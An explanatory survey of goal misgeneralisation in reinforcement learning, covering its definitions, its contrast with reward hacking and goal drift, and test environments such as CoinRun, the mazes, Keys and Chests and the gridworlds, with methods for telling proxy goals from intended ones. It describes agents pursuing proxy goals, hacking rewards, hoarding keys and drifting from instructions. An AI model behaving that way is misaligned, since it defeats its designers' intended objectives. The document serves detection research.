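# Objective misgeneralisation in long-horizon reinforcement learning: detecting it, and whether hierarchical methods reduce it

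## What objective misgeneralisation is and what long tasks add

Objective misgeneralisation occurs when a trained agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. Most papers call it goal misgeneralisation. Researchers have studied it mainly in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from numerical rewards for its actions. The failure is hard to notice in advance because the unintended goal coincided with the intended one during training, so pursuing it also earned high reward.

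Objective misgeneralisation is most serious in agents that act for hundreds of steps with little supervision, because they can do a lot in pursuit of the wrong goal before anyone checks. One possible remedy is a hierarchical agent, in which a manager chooses subgoals and a worker carries them out. However, much of the research on hierarchical agents measures how well they perform their tasks, not what goal they have learned.

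### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Our example is a robot that carries parcels through a warehouse. At each step the robot is in a *state* (where it stands, what it holds, where the shelves are) and takes an *action*, such as moving, lifting or setting down. Its *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The designers write a *reward function*, which returns a number after each action. Here it returns 1 when a parcel arrives at the loading bay printed on its label, and 0 otherwise. A run from a starting state to an end is an *episode*, and the record of its states, actions and rewards is a *trajectory*.

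Training changes the policy so as to raise the expected *return*, which is the discounted sum of the rewards in a run. In the notation of Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, a run with rewards $r_0, r_1, r_2, \dots$ has the return

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

and the value of a policy, $J(\pi)$, is the average of $G$ over the runs that the policy produces. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 adds 0.90 to the return if it comes after 10 steps, 0.37 after 100 steps and less than 0.01 after 500.

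The *horizon* is the number of steps over which an agent acts and its results count. Designers can set it directly. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, for example, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents in mazes where every episode ended within 200 steps. A discount factor also shortens the horizon in practice, as the figures above show, because very late rewards hardly affect what the agent learns.

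The reward function usually affects the policy only during training. After that, the policy maps states to actions without using the reward function. So if the policy learned the wrong regularity during training, a correct reward function won't stop the policy from acting on it.

### Two definitions

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that trained on a reward function $R$ and now faces a changed environment. Objective misgeneralisation occurs if the agent collects little reward there because it still acts capably but appears to optimise some other reward function $R'$. The awkward part is "acts capably". Langosco and colleagues make it precise by comparing two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$. Perhaps it came from an "agent", meaning a policy that pursues some reward function; or perhaps it came from a "device",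 a policy that optimises nothing in particular. Each explanation is an average over many candidates, with prior weights $\eta$:

$$p_{\rm agt}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\rm agt}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\rm agt}(R), \qquad p_{\rm dev}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\rm dev}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\rm dev}(d)$$

A policy has misgeneralised its goal if its reward in the new environment is low and $p_{\rm agt}(\tau) > p_{\rm dev}(\tau)$ on average over its runs. In a small grid of squares, where the sums are feasible, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy was goal-directed when it reliably walked to the goal's old position, and 0.07 when it got stuck. Langosco and colleagues concede that the sums quickly become intractable in larger environments and that a useful prior over objectives is hard to write down. The definition is therefore more useful for clarifying the term than for testing policies.

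Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, start from tasks. A model is capable of a task in a given setting if a little tuning, compared with learning from scratch, would make it perform the task well there. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it performs the corresponding task well with no tuning at all. Objective misgeneralisation then occurs when three things hold in the test setting:

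- the model's capabilities include those necessary for the intended goal;
- its behaviour is not consistent with that goal;
- its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

Shah and colleagues call their account of capability provisional.

Langosco and colleagues' definition covers only reinforcement learning, while Shah and colleagues' covers any learning system, including a language model that works from a few examples in its prompt. The definitions also differ on capability. Suppose the warehouse robot moves to a building where the labels are in a script its camera cannot resolve, and it avoids every obstacle but goes to the wrong bay. Langosco and colleagues would count this as objective misgeneralisation because the robot moves purposefully but earns low reward. Shah and colleagues would count it only if brief tuning would enable the robot to read the labels; otherwise, it is a capability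 failure. Reporting objective misgeneralisation in this stricter sense therefore requires evidence that the agent could have done the right thing.

Both definitions describe behaviour and don't require finding a goal represented inside the network. Brown and Young still give some reason to take the word "goal" seriously. They trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, then placed each agent in 276 kinds of maze with two objects to choose from. In about 90% of the pairs held back for checking, a single score per object was enough to predict which of the two an agent would reach more often. The training had not required the agents' choices between new pairs to be that orderly.

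### Four failures in one warehouse

Suppose a lamp glows above any bay where a lorry is waiting, and during training the only lorry was always at the bay on the parcel's label. The intended objective is "take the parcel to the bay on its label". "Take the parcel to a lit bay" is a *proxy objective*, a goal that earned high reward in training because it coincided with the intended one. In the working warehouse, several lorries wait at once, so several bays are lit. The examples below show objective misgeneralisation in this warehouse and three failures that a supervisor might confuse with it.

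| Failure | What happens | Skills | Score on the reward function as written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective misgeneralisation | The robot steers neatly around shelves and people and leaves the parcel at the nearest lit bay, whatever its label | Intact | Low |
| Capability failure | In a building with a new floor plan, the robot circles in an aisle | Lost | Low |
| Reward misspecification with reward hacking | The designers paid for each scan at the correct bay, and the robot carries one parcel back and forth past the scanner | Intact | High |
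| Goal drift | A language model at the dispatch desk has instructions to meet deadlines; after hundreds of messages about fuel costs it holds urgent parcels until the lorries are full | Intact | Often no reward during the run; the instruction is the yardstick |

The distinction between objective misgeneralisation and capability failure matters because fixing one can make the other worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes an agent that plans with learned models of the world and of reward. Better world knowledge would reduce the agent's capability failures, but if its reward model is skewed, that knowledge could also make it pursue the wrong goal more effectively. Competence can also make the error more harmful. In a simulated game that Shah and colleagues examined, an agent that kept following a misleading partner did far worse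 than one acting at random.

Reward misspecification means that the reward function itself fails to express the intended objective, and reward hacking means gaining high reward by exploiting that flaw. Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi'),$$

so that a change which looks like progress on one is a loss on the other. In their example a householder values three clean rooms equally but rewards a robot only for the attic. Cleaning the attic alone then beats cleaning the bedroom and kitchen on the written reward, and loses on the true one. There is a trap in the vocabulary here. Skalse and colleagues use "proxy" for a flawed reward function that the designers wrote, whereas in objective misgeneralisation the proxy is a goal that the agent acquired although the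 written reward was correct.

Langosco and colleagues note in a footnote that a reward-hacking agent scores highly on the reward function, while a misgeneralising agent scores poorly. An evaluator can therefore tell the two apart by computing the written reward for the suspicious run. This works when the reward is a piece of code, but less well when it came from human judgement. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an early language model trained on human preferences, which gave advice on how to steal from a shop. That may have been a misgeneralised goal of being informative. But the people who rated its answers were told to put helpfulness first, so they might have rewarded that answer, and Shah and colleagues leave the case open.

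Goal drift is a departure from instructions during a run. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, observed it in language-model agents managing a simulated stock portfolio, and examined the growing record of the run and competing goals that the agents met along the way as possible causes. The agents received no further training. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found that most newer models held to their instructions under the original pressure, but many drifted when they took over a run from a weaker agent that had already drifted. Trouble that starts late in a run can be drift, but it can also come from a misgeneralised goal that stayed hidden until the surroundings changed. A better test than timing is to place a fresh copy of the agent, with its instructions but without the history, in the state where the trouble appeared. If the copy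 behaves well, the history is more likely the cause.

### Why a correct reward function is not enough

The warehouse reward function is correct, because it rewards only deliveries to the labelled bay. But in every training episode, a robot that follows labels and a robot that follows lamps make the same deliveries and collect the same reward. Training selects among policies by reward, so these episodes cannot favour either robot. Shah and colleagues describe the feedback in such cases as underspecified, which does not mean incorrect.

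Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, put this into mathematics. Let $\theta$ be one configuration of the environment, such as one arrangement of parcels and lorries, and let $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ in it under reward function $R$. With $R$ for the intended objective and $\tilde R$ for the proxy, a configuration fails to distinguish them if

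$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta),$$

that is, if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended objective. A *distinguishing environment* is one where pursuing the proxy and pursuing the intended objective lead to different behaviour. In the formal version, some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short on the intended objective by more than a constant $C$.

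A handful of distinguishing episodes in training may not be enough to rule out a policy that pursues the proxy, because practical training stops at a policy that is nearly optimal. Suppose returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a share $\alpha$ of training configurations are distinguishing, and training stops within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, some policy counts as nearly optimal in training but pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment, where it loses more than $\beta C$ of the intended return ($\beta$ is the share of distinguishing configurations in deployment). For example, if lamp and label disagree in one training episode out of a hundred, the lamp-following robot loses at most 0.01 in average return, so it would count as nearly optimal in a training run that stops within 0.02 of the optimum.

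The theorem shows that such a policy can exist, but not whether training will find it. That depends on what the network and the algorithm learn most easily. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour proxies that use simpler features or give reward more often than the intended objective. Brown and Young found that goals from a first stage of training often survived a second stage with a different goal, and that shape usually guided their agents more than colour. Colour mattered more in a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, where an agent trained on a yellow line preferred a yellow gem to a red line 89% of the time. A general rule about whether shape or colour matters more would therefore have failed in one of these mazes. It is also not known how common the failure is outside such experiments. Shah and colleagues say that they designed many of their examples to display it, and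 that the examples are therefore weak evidence of its frequency.

### From learned optimisation to the present name

The idea grew out of a narrower worry that Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues raised in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They asked what would follow if training produced a network that itself searched for plans that score well on some internal criterion. They called such a network a mesa-optimiser and its criterion the mesa-objective, as distinct from the base objective on which training selects. Their toy example is an agent that earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, it may head for the doors or for the red objects. If it heads for the red objects, they wrote, "its capabilities might generalize while its objective does not". They called matching the mesa-objective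 to the base objective inner alignment, and writing a base objective that expresses the designers' intentions outer alignment.

An agent can chase red things competently without running any recognisable planning procedure, so objective misgeneralisation does not require search inside the network. By 2021 Langosco and colleagues were using "objective robustness failure" for the behaviour itself, whatever its inner cause. They later adopted "goal misgeneralization" from Shah and colleagues to avoid having two names for one phenomenon and to prevent confusion with reward misspecification. Abdel Sadek and colleagues recall that Paul Christiano had drawn a similar line in 2018 between "benign" failures of generalisation, where the agent is merely incapable, and "malign" ones, where it is capable and pursues something unintended.

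### What long tasks may add

Neither definition mentions task length, but length might make objective misgeneralisation more likely or more harmful in four ways. These are hypotheses, supported by arguments and a few small experiments.

In a long task, some achievements almost always come before the reward, and the agent may come to pursue them for their own sake. One reason, according to Hubinger and colleagues, is that an agent that values a useful intermediate state directly doesn't have to work out each time how that state serves a distant goal. In their example, a child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to reason that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. By this argument, the more steps there are between the state and the goal, the more reasoning the agent should avoid. Ngo and colleagues add that many different tasks require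 resources, so training on all of them could steadily reinforce a goal of acquiring resources, even if the rewards are correct.

The clearest case so far comes from Langosco and colleagues, whose agent was rewarded only for opening chests but kept gathering keys long after it had enough. They varied the ratio of keys to chests but not the distance between a key and a chest. Arike and colleagues varied how long language-model agents followed a temporary goal before returning to the main one, and all four models drifted more after a longer temporary phase. This result is suggestive, but it concerns goal drift within a run and cannot show what reward-based training would have instilled.

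An agent may meet circumstances late in a run that its training episodes were too short to contain. Shah and colleagues tested this in a small game where apples earn reward, monsters reduce it, and shields are useful only against monsters. An agent trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around it. In 200-step runs, it kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone and collected fewer apples as a result, though it did not ignore them altogether. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on the full 200. The failure arose because the short episodes rarely included play without monsters, and longer training episodes prevented it by including more.

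Ngo and colleagues suggest that a goal will often extend to runs longer than those in training, because "follow instructions" may be simpler to represent than "follow instructions up to a particular time step".

The longer an agent acts, the more it changes its surroundings. In another game by Shah and colleagues, an agent earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back faster when more were standing. At first the agent chopped so poorly that every improvement earned it more reward, and its experience was therefore consistent with both "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably". Once it became skilled, it usually cleared the whole forest and then earned almost nothing for a long period before it learned to chop sustainably. When Shah and colleagues set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the trees died out permanently.

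This mechanism is difficult to isolate. In the monster game, too, the agent had often destroyed the monsters itself, so the experiment mixes the effect of a longer run with the effect of the agent's own actions. Removing the monsters at a fixed step, regardless of what the agent does, could separate the two effects. The agent's behaviour in the tree game could also have a simpler explanation, that it was still learning and had not yet experienced scarcity.

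If the robot receives a single reward at the end of a 200-step episode, the learning algorithm has only one number for evaluating 200 choices. Very different routes can earn the same reward, and an agent can take the same route for very different reasons. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the second possibility with a button that switches on a lamp after ten seconds, where the reward depends on the lamp. An agent that values pressing the button and an agent that values light will both press as often as they can, so selecting agents by their results cannot distinguish them. The timing of the reward does show that it depends on the light, because it arrives when the lamp turns on rather than when the button is pressed, but training based only on the agent's output may not use that information.

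More frequent rewards would help where the routes differ and the designers know which one they want. They would not help in the button and lamp example as long as both agents keep pressing the button. They also add a risk, because rewarding intermediate steps makes those steps worth pursuing for themselves. If those rewards are wrong, the result is reward misspecification.

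## Building a test that separates the proxy from the intended goal

To find out whether an agent has learned a proxy objective, a tester puts the agent in a distinguishing environment and watches what it does. The warehouse robot example illustrates the five steps of this procedure.

1. State the intended objective precisely enough to settle the test cases in advance. "Deliver parcels to the loading bays" leaves open what the robot should do when the labelled bay is dark. The warehouse reward function settles it, because it pays for arrival at the labelled bay whether or not a lorry is waiting there.
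2. List the features that always accompanied reward in training, including those that seem too trivial to matter.
3. Build environments in which one of these features departs from the intended objective, and leave the others alone.
4. Keep the required skills unchanged. The shelves, the floor plan and the script on the labels stay as they were, and the robot must be able to reach the labelled bay.
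5. Run the trained agent many times with learning switched off, and record where it went, including the runs in which it got nowhere.

Each entry in the list from step 2 needs its own environment, and the tester should write down the two predictions before running anything.

| Feature that accompanied reward | Test environment | If the robot follows labels | If the robot follows the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
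| The labelled bay was lit | Only a different bay is lit | It goes to the dark bay | It goes to the lit bay |
| The labelled bay was on the east wall | The labelled bay is on the west wall | It goes west | It goes east |
| Another robot was heading for the same bay | The other robot heads elsewhere | It ignores the other robot | It follows the other robot |
| Each delivery used up a trolley, and trolleys were scarce | Trolleys outnumber parcels | It takes one trolley per parcel | It gathers spare trolleys while parcels wait |

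Shah and colleagues also required that the agent's test behaviour in each of their own examples be nearly optimal for some non-trivial task. This excludes agents that are merely incompetent.

### CoinRun

Langosco and colleagues adapted their main tests from Procgen, a set of simple video games in which a program generates the levels, so an agent has to learn to play rather than memorise a route. They usually trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin ends the episode and earns a reward of 10, the only reward in the game.

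During training the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. For the test, Langosco and colleagues moved it to a random place the agent could reach. The agent still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. A capability failure in the same game looks quite different. In their conference slides, Langosco and colleagues produce one by changing the contrast of the image the agent sees.

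An agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes touch it by chance, so Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. Their agents missed the real coin somewhat less often than this baseline, even when every training level had the coin at the end, so the coin may have attracted them slightly. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network with memory. Their agent earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, which is stronger evidence that it was not aiming for the coin at all.

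Running to the end of the level is consistent with at least two proxies, "move right" and "go to the wall", so anyone who only moved the coin could easily have named the wrong one. Langosco and colleagues separated the two by making the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, so "move right" describes its behaviour better. But the critic, which estimates future reward and guides the policy's training, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. The policy and the critic had therefore learned different proxies.

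Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents with the coin placed at random in a small share of the levels. When that share was 2%, or about 2,000 levels at their usual training size, the agents ran past the coin much less often, and larger shares reduced the failure further. The paper shows these rates only in a graph. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later cited the result as showing that 2% prevents the failure, but the original paper claimed only a great improvement.

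Shah and colleagues instead varied the range of positions where the coin could appear in training. When it could appear anywhere in the rightmost 20% of a level, the agent learned to reach it anywhere in a test level.

### The two mazes

In the first maze test, Maze I, the agent is a mouse that earns reward for reaching a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues kept the cheese in the upper right corner throughout training. When they then put it in random places, the mouse still went to the corner. They also tried placing the cheese at random within a region around the corner, and enlarged that region from one training run to the next. Agents trained with larger regions did better in fully random mazes, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large. The maze needed more variety in position than CoinRun, where a little had been enough.

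Moving the cheese does not always produce a useful test. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who rebuilt this maze with the cheese in the upper left corner, describe cases where it does not. If walls cut off the cheese, every agent fails. If the cheese blocks the only route to the corner, a corner-seeking mouse eats it on the way and appears to be seeking the cheese. If walls cut off the corner, all behaviour is equally good for the proxy. Such a maze can still meet the formal definition of a distinguishing environment, because a policy that avoids the cheese is then among the best for the proxy, but the mouse's behaviour reveals little about whether it was seeking the corner. A good test maze has separate, open routes to the cheese and the corner.

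Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed some unsolvable mazes in their tests, so they included agents trained only on mazes with randomly placed cheese to show what score was attainable. They also fixed the walls and the mouse's starting point in one maze and moved the cheese through 122 positions. Some agents did badly with the cheese in certain positions although they coped with others, a pattern that an average over random mazes would have hidden.

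In the second maze test, Maze II, Langosco and colleagues placed all the objects at random so that position gave no clue. The agent, which had trained on a yellow line, usually chose the yellow gem over the red line. This is misgeneralisation if the designers decided in the first step of the procedure that they wanted lines, but a success if they wanted yellow things.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, also found that the agent could not see all the test objects equally well. The game shrinks each image from 512 pixels across to 64 before the agent receives it, which made line-shaped objects vanish about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. The agent's preference for the gem could therefore have been partly due to the gem being visible more often. The researchers redrew the objects, switched to small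 mazes without dead ends, and trained a new agent, which still preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

They then trained 100 agents by the same procedure, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the training levels. Most preferred the gem to the red line, but several equally capable agents had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line. Their explanation is that yellow on a screen is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow object through either colour channel. To an agent that relies on the green channel, a green line looks like the goal. Colour versus shape was thus a human distinction, and the test partly measured an arbitrary choice of channel. With black backgrounds, an agent's preference between green and red lines accounted for only a little over half of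 the variation in how often it chose the gem over the red line, so the choice of channel isn't the whole explanation.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek's scoring is worth copying. They measured skill by average episode length, which was 4 steps for a trained agent and 96 for a random one. To calibrate their measure of preference, they hid one of the two objects and found that an agent walking to the other stepped on the hidden one about 20% of the time. An agent that reaches one object first in 80% of runs may therefore be heading for it every time.

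### Keys and Chests

The Keys and Chests test concerns an instrumental goal, something the agent needs in order to earn reward. The agent earns reward only by opening chests, and each chest takes one key. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. Because keys were scarce, an agent could do well by collecting every key and opening chests as it met them. In the test, keys outnumbered chests two to one, and the agent collected all the keys before it opened the last chest.

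The top right corner of the screen shows the keys that the agent already holds, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach those pictures while chests remained unopened. This suggests that it had learned to pursue things that look like keys, whether or not they could open anything.

The reward is a poor measure of this failure. In the version by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the training mazes have 3 keys and 10 chests, and the test mazes have 10 keys and 3 chests. An agent can open at most three chests in either. With their discount factor of 0.999 and limit of 128 steps, a chest opened on the last step still contributes 0.88 to the return. An agent can therefore take long detours for useless keys and lose little reward, provided it opens the chests before time runs out. It makes sense to count keys as well, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues recorded the average number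 the agent held, since an agent with more than three is probably collecting them for their own sake.

They also measured how common distinguishing levels had to be in training before the failure went away. With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, it persisted until they made up about 10% of the total, both in Keys and Chests and in the maze with the cheese in the corner. In their version of Maze II, where the mouse must choose between cheese and a dish, about 1% was enough. The 2% in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold. (Other training methods needed fewer such levels.)

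### Tests in which time changes the situation

In all these tests, the designers changed the environment before the episode began. Testing an agent that acts over many steps also requires cases where the environment changes during the run. Three experiments by Shah and colleagues are useful here.

In Monster Gridworld, an agent trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone. The game starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters on a 14-by-14 grid. If a monster hits an agent that is carrying a shield, the monster and the shield both disappear. The agent should therefore switch from collecting shields to collecting apples partway through an episode.

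Shah and colleagues tracked apples, shields and monsters throughout each 200-step test. Totals alone would have obscured the result, since collecting shields is sensible at the start. They also ran an agent that moved at random, to measure how many shields an agent picks up just by walking over them. Once the monsters were gone, the agents trained on 100 or 200 steps picked up shields at roughly the random rate. The agent trained on 25 steps stayed above that rate, which is the evidence that it had learned the proxy. Shah and colleagues place its goal in the middle of a spectrum from collecting shields only when monsters are around to always collecting them. Because a test like this measures a degree of misgeneralisation, a tester who must report pass or fail has to set a threshold beforehand.

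For each training length, Shah and colleagues trained ten agents and dropped the best and the worst before averaging. The resulting average fairly represents a typical agent, but this method is less suitable for a safety test because the tester is often looking for the worst agent.

Tree Gridworld, where an agent earns reward by chopping trees, has no separate test phase. The agent acts and learns without a break in 256 copies of a small grid, and no episode ever ends. With $n$ trees standing out of a possible $n_{\max} = 10$, the chance that a new tree appears is

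$$r = \max\left(r_{\min},\ r_{\max}\,\frac{\log(1+n)}{\log(1+n_{\max})}\right)$$

with $r_{\max} = 0.3$ and $r_{\min} = 10^{-6}$. This comes to 0.29 with nine trees standing, 0.17 with three and 0.09 with one. With none it is one in a million. The penalty for overcutting is mild until the last tree falls and then enormous, and a clumsy agent hardly ever fells the last tree.

If the agent chops little during the run, it may have learned restraint, or it may have run out of trees. To tell these apart, Shah and colleagues copied the policy at various points in training and ran each copy for 200 steps in a grid where every felled tree grew back at once, which kept the number of trees constant. A copy scored 0 if it chopped about as much as an agent moving at random, and 1 if it chopped as much as one that always went for trees. Around the time of the collapse, the agent still went for trees when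 only one to three were standing. By the end of training, it left them almost entirely alone until there were seven or more. Shah and colleagues point out that the score is flawed because they scattered the trees at random, whereas in the real run the surviving trees tend to be far from the agent. The method should still work for other agents that change their surroundings, since a tester can put a copy of the policy into states that the agent would rarely produce by itself.

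In the third experiment, an agent in a three-dimensional world had to visit five coloured spheres in an order it did not know. It was rewarded for visiting the next correct sphere and penalised for visiting a wrong one. During training, it sometimes had an expert partner, a bot that visited the spheres in the right order and might drop out partway through. The agent learned to follow the partner and remember the order. Shah and colleagues then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert", which always went to a wrong sphere. The agent followed the anti-expert and was penalised repeatedly.

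The agent could observe its own past rewards, so it had the information to notice that something was wrong. A sensible agent would have followed the partner to the first wrong sphere or two and then started to explore. A test with a single decision per episode could not have revealed that the agent would persist despite repeated penalties. Shah and colleagues also removed the partner's dropouts from the test, so they changed two things at once, but they ran the agent with an expert partner and with a random partner under the same conditions for comparison. To show what lost skills would look like, they turned the agent's view upside down, and the agent got stuck near the top of the map. Other researchers had built the agent to study how it learns from its companions, so nobody had designed it to fail in this way.

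### Which features to vary, and how far

The list of features that accompanied reward has no natural end because, as Shah and colleagues point out, a great deal stays fixed throughout any training run. In their hypothetical example, an assistant learns to arrange a woman's social life before the Covid pandemic and keeps booking restaurants during it. They suggest research to estimate what share of such fixed features cause misgeneralisation when varied. With that estimate, testers would know how long their lists need to be.

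The list should also include features from earlier stages of training, since Brown and Young found that goals from a first stage can survive a second. A tester who looked only at the final stage would miss those features.

Brown and Young tested every pairing of 24 objects, so they didn't have to choose which proxies to test. The objects combined four colours and six shapes, including a colour and two shapes that none of the agents had met as a goal. They offered each agent each pair 100 times and recorded which object it reached first, or that it reached neither before time ran out. This took 27,600 episodes per agent, which is feasible with short episodes in an 8-by-8 maze. It may not be feasible when episodes run to thousands of steps, and a tester would then have to start with the proxies that seem easiest to learn.

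A small departure from training can reveal more than a large one. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples of arithmetic expressions, each with exactly two unknowns, in which the computer asks for the missing values and then answers. Gopher responded correctly to expressions with one or three unknowns. When there were none, it asked pointless questions, such as what the value of 6 was. It had learned the rule "ask at least one question before answering", which matches the intended rule except when there are no unknowns. A tester who only increased the number of unknowns, even to thirty, would have missed the error.

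Changing the environment too much can also damage the agent's skills, and then a low score is not evidence about its goal. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a blue one, some agents lost part of their ability to navigate. To check for this problem, Abdel Sadek and colleagues also scored their agents on levels where the two goals agree, and by the proxy's standard on levels where they conflict. The agents did well on both, which shows that they could still navigate and were using that skill to pursue the proxy. It does not quite show that they could have achieved the intended objective. In Maze II, a simple extra check would be to offer the red line by itself. An agent that goes straight to it can evidently see and reach it.

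### What a clean result rules out

If an agent collects the coin wherever the tester puts it, neither "move right" nor "go to the wall" can fully describe its goal. The goal could still be "go to anything that is the colour of the coin", because the coin looked the same in every level. The Maze II experiments ran into the same problem. Each new object showed that an apparent preference was made up of narrower ones, and the last explanation still left nearly half of the variation unaccounted for.

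The number of test levels also limits the conclusion. If an agent passes all of 1,000 independent test levels, its true failure rate on levels of that kind is probably below 0.3% (the 95% upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of levels). This bound doesn't apply to levels that the generator rarely or never produces.

A clean result also doesn't carry over to a retrained agent. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, varying only the random seed. Only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. If the true rate of such agents is 1 in 512, a tester would need to train about 1,500 to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Most developers of large systems couldn't train even a second copy for this purpose, so they have to repeat the test on the exact version they deploy.

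### Later use, and longer runs

Researchers were still using the maze designs in 2025 and 2026, though mostly in new code. In 2025, Abdel Sadek and colleagues rebuilt the two mazes and Keys and Chests as simple grids; they cited CoinRun but did not run it. Brown and Young wrote a new maze for their 2026 study of colour and shape. The main attraction of the grids is speed. A training run in the original games took Langosco and colleagues about 30 hours on one graphics processor, while the standard method takes 40 to 60 minutes in the 2025 grids, albeit on a newer processor. A team can therefore run many seeds and variants. However, the grids are even further from realistic tasks than the original games. To get a clear failure, Abdel Sadek and colleagues also gave the dish six times as many input channels as the cheese.

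These tests provide little evidence about very long runs. The stated episode limits are 128 steps in the 2025 grids, 200 in Monster Gridworld and in Brown and Young's mazes, and 500 in the original Maze. Tree Gridworld runs indefinitely, but it shows an agent that is still learning. Showing that an agent keeps its intended objective over thousands of steps therefore requires a test of that length. One such test could make the same change at different points in otherwise identical runs, such as removing the monsters at step 50, 500 or 5,000. If the agent adapts to the early change but not to the late one, the length of the run itself matters. If it fails to adapt at all three points, a short test would have been enough to find the problem.

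## Measuring which goal an agent has learned

The tester has to infer from the test runs which goal the agent has learned. Average reward is not enough for this, because it falls both when an agent loses its skills and when it uses them to pursue a different goal.

### Sorting the outcomes

Suppose a tester runs three agents on 100 CoinRun levels each, with the coin placed at random, and sorts the episodes by how they ended. The tester then repeats the levels with an invisible coin that has no effect, and counts how often each agent passes through the coin's position. The figures in this example are invented.

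| Agent | Died or got stuck | Reached the end wall without the coin | Reached the coin | Passed through the invisible coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 62 | 30 | 24 |
| B | 55 | 20 | 25 | 22 |
| C | 7 | 3 | 90 | 24 |

With 10 points per coin, A and B earned similar average rewards, 3.0 and 2.5. But A got past every obstacle in 62 levels and left the coin behind, which suggests it learned the wrong goal. B died or got stuck in more than half of its runs. If B survives nearly all of its training levels, then its skills didn't carry over to the altered levels, and this is mainly a capability failure. B's goal remains unclear, because an agent that dies early could have been heading for either the coin or the wall.

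Langosco and colleagues used the same categories, but they counted deaths and stuck runs only on the training levels, and missed coins only on the altered ones. Counting both kinds of failure on both sets of levels is safer, because an agent may be competent in training and lose its skills only when the levels change.

The last column is needed because the coin often lies on the way to the wall. Agent A's 30 coins look like a partial success until one sees that it would have touched about 24 of them anyway. If an agent aims for the coin in a share $q$ of its runs and otherwise touches it by accident at rate $b$, it will reach the coin at the rate

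$$c = q + (1-q)\,b, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = \frac{c-b}{1-b}.$$

This gives $(0.30-0.24)/0.76$, or about 8%, for A and about 87% for C. A's 8% could easily be due to chance, because with 100 episodes in each condition, the 6-point gap has a standard error of about 6 points. A thousand episodes in each condition would reduce the standard error to 2 points.

The baseline should count every run in which the agent touches the invisible coin, even if the agent dies later. An agent may do both in one run because the invisible coin, unlike the visible one, doesn't end the episode. If such runs aren't counted as touches, the baseline is too low and the agent appears to pursue the coin more than it does.

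### Agent or device

Sorting works when the tester already suspects a particular proxy. The agent-versus-device comparison in Langosco and colleagues' definition is more general, testing whether any goal explains the agent's path better than a mechanical rule would.

Langosco and colleagues computed the agent and device mixtures in a grid of 20 by 20 squares. On the agent side, every accessible square was a possible goal, with equal weight. For each goal, the imagined agent takes the best step with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and a random step otherwise, and the calculation averages over all values of $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 1:

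$$p_{\rm agt}(\tau \mid R) = \int_0^1 p_\varepsilon(\tau \mid R)\,d\varepsilon$$

A clumsy agent can therefore still count as an agent. A device, by contrast, detects only the kind of square directly in front of it (empty, wall, start or goal) and has a fixed response to each. It can follow a rule such as "go straight until you hit a wall, then turn left", but it cannot head for a distant place. The results below are negative logarithms, so a lower number means a better explanation.

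| Path | Agent mixture | Device mixture | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks to the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Walks to the old position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random from an unfamiliar start | 72 | 69 | 0.07 |
| Walks to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

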